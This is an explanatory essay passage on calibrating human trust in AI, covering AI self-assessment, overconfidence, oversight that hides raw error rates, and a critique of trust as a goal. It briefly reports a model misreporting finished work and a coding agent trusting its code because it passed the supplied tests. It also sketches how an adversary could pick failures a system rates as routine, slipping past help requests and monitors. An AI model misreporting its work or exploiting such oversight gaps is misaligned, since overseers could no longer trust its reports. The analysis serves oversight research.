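Each program mislabelled ten of the 50 pictures. People let through nearly half of these errors with the ordinary program and about a quarter with the better one. They also reported 34% more trust in the better one. In a second round with eight other people, the program predicted the user's trust instead of reacting only to whether the user had complied, and the difference in trust was 52%.

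Both programs were equally accurate, so higher trust alone is not an improvement. The better evidence is that people took over less when the program was right and more when it was wrong, so their trust had become more specific. But the sample was small, everyone in it had experience with AI, and Warmsley and colleagues have applied for a patent on the technology. The pictures were also clear enough that people could label them at a glance. Someone who can't judge the answer would need the program's self-assessment more and be less able to tell when that assessment was wrong.

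Language models can state their confidence in words, but Dykstra's warning that AI systems sound confident with or without good grounds applies to these self-assessments too. A model that misreports finished work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, is unlikely to be a better judge of work it hasn't started. In the study above, a coding agent that judged its code by the supplied tests would have been equally confident in the correct solutions and those with hidden faults.

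A user can test a model's predictions by asking for a probability of success before each task and recording what happens. If the model gives 90% for each of 100 tasks and completes 70, it is overconfident. A model that gives 70% every time and completes 70 is right on average, but it isn't much help because its predictions don't show the user which 30 tasks to check. To be useful, the predictions must be right on average and higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail.

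### What a machine can't detect in itself

A system can report only the uncertainty it can detect. KataGo kept estimating a high chance of winning while it was losing to the cyclic attack, because the network that misjudged the position also produced the estimate.

A system's self-assessment can make an undiscovered weakness more dangerous. Suppose a system fails in 2% of cases and asks for help in 5%, which include three-quarters of its failures. When it doesn't ask, it fails about 0.5% of the time, and a user who can tolerate 1% may reasonably stop checking those cases. Now suppose an update introduces a weakness that causes failures in another 1% of cases, all of which the system rates as routine. An adversary would choose cases like these. The failure rate when the system doesn't ask for help triples to about 1.6%, but it asks as often as before. A user who had learned to rely on its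 requests for help would not be checking these cases, but someone who distrusted the whole system still would be.

Running several models and treating their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty helps with some of these failures. It would probably help less with weaknesses the models share, such as the cyclic weakness in Go programs. Checking for unfamiliar situations is also limited because the system compares only the features it records. A car that misreads a taped stop sign may not flag the sign as unfamiliar.

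A system that requests help also needs someone able to give it. The Waymo behind the school bus in Austin correctly requested help but received a wrong answer, and in the San Francisco blackout too many cars requested help at once. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee an accurate self-assessment in novel situations. Self-assessment is still useful for ordinary errors, which are most errors, but it isn't a reason to stop looking for others.

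### When corrections hide the machine's errors

Good human supervision creates a different problem, because it can make a poor machine look good. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates a system's raw success rate, before anyone corrects its work, from the success rate of what it finally delivers. If r is the raw rate and reviewers catch and repair a share c of the errors, the delivered rate is

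r + (1 − r)c.

In a software workflow that Azevedo reconstructed, the success rate at the review stage was 62% before review and 90% after, which implies that reviewers caught about 74% of the errors. A manager who saw only the 90% might decide that the system no longer needed review, but without review the rate would drop to 62%.

Corrections also hide declines in a system's raw success rate. By the formula, the delivered rate falls by only 1 − c times the fall in the raw rate. If reviewers catch 74% of errors and the raw rate falls from 82% to 62%, the delivered rate falls only from about 95% to 90%. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that based a system's authority on corrected results gave it 36% too much authority.

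The remedy is to record results both before and after correction. Utah's physician reviews do part of this by counting how often doctors disagree with the program. But such records contain only the errors that reviewers notice. In the coding study, 143 of the agent's initial solutions passed the supplied tests, but 71 of these were faulty. Participants repaired 28 of the faulty ones. If nobody damaged the correct code, a log of their repairs would show a success rate of 80% before correction and 100% after, when the true rates were 50% and 70%.

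An employer who knew that reviewers catch 39% of faults could divide the 28 repairs by 0.39 to get the true number of faults, about 71. The employer can estimate the catch rate by planting faults, provided they resemble the real ones. If the planted faults are as easy to catch as the billing fault, reviewers will appear to catch 75%, and the employer will estimate only 37 faults. The employer can't plant kinds of fault that nobody has thought of, so the catch rate for those remains unknown.

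Azevedo tested the theory almost entirely on simulations that share its assumptions, so figures like the 36% may not carry over to real companies. But the effect of corrections on the record follows from simple arithmetic, and it occurs wherever people fix a machine's work without recording the fix.

### Is trust the right target?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol argue that researchers rely too heavily on calibrated trust as the goal for AI that helps people make decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. A program recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The program deserved trust about the distance, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

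Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large worlds, where they aren't. Calibrating trust requires judging whether the machine's output was correct, but in a large world there may be no correct answer to compare it with. People may also change their goals as they think, sometimes because of the machine's output. Relying on advice is also only one way to handle uncertainty, and a study that only asks people whether to accept a recommendation doesn't test whether they were solving the right problem.

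One reply is that researchers should define trust more precisely rather than abandon it. Guo and colleagues, whose work Benk and Sokol discuss, define appropriate reliance by comparing people's choices with the best choice a rational decision-maker could make from the same information. Hullman and colleagues found that many experiments define the decision problem too vaguely to support conclusions about whether people decided well. Benk and Sokol answer that this approach assumes known goals and outcomes, so it works only after the hard work of establishing them is done.

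They are right about that, but a stronger reply is that the hiker's trust wasn't specific enough. A tool that measures distance accurately should be trusted about distance but not about shelter, and a hiker who understood this would not have let it choose the path. The reliance rule also compares relying on a system with the best alternative, which can include waiting for the fog to clear. But neither point helps a hiker who never thinks of shelter or waiting. Benk and Sokol want AI to help with this by working out goals and options with the user.

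Users would also have to trust such help. A hiker who asks a program what to consider has to decide whether its list is complete, which is harder to check than the length of a path. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply the idea of calibrating trust too widely, not that trust is irrelevant. Calibrated trust remains a sensible goal when someone can say what a correct result is, as with renewing a prescription or writing a billing function. Nobody can count the machine's successes on a question such as whether to change careers, so a user may do better to ask it for options and objections than for an answer.
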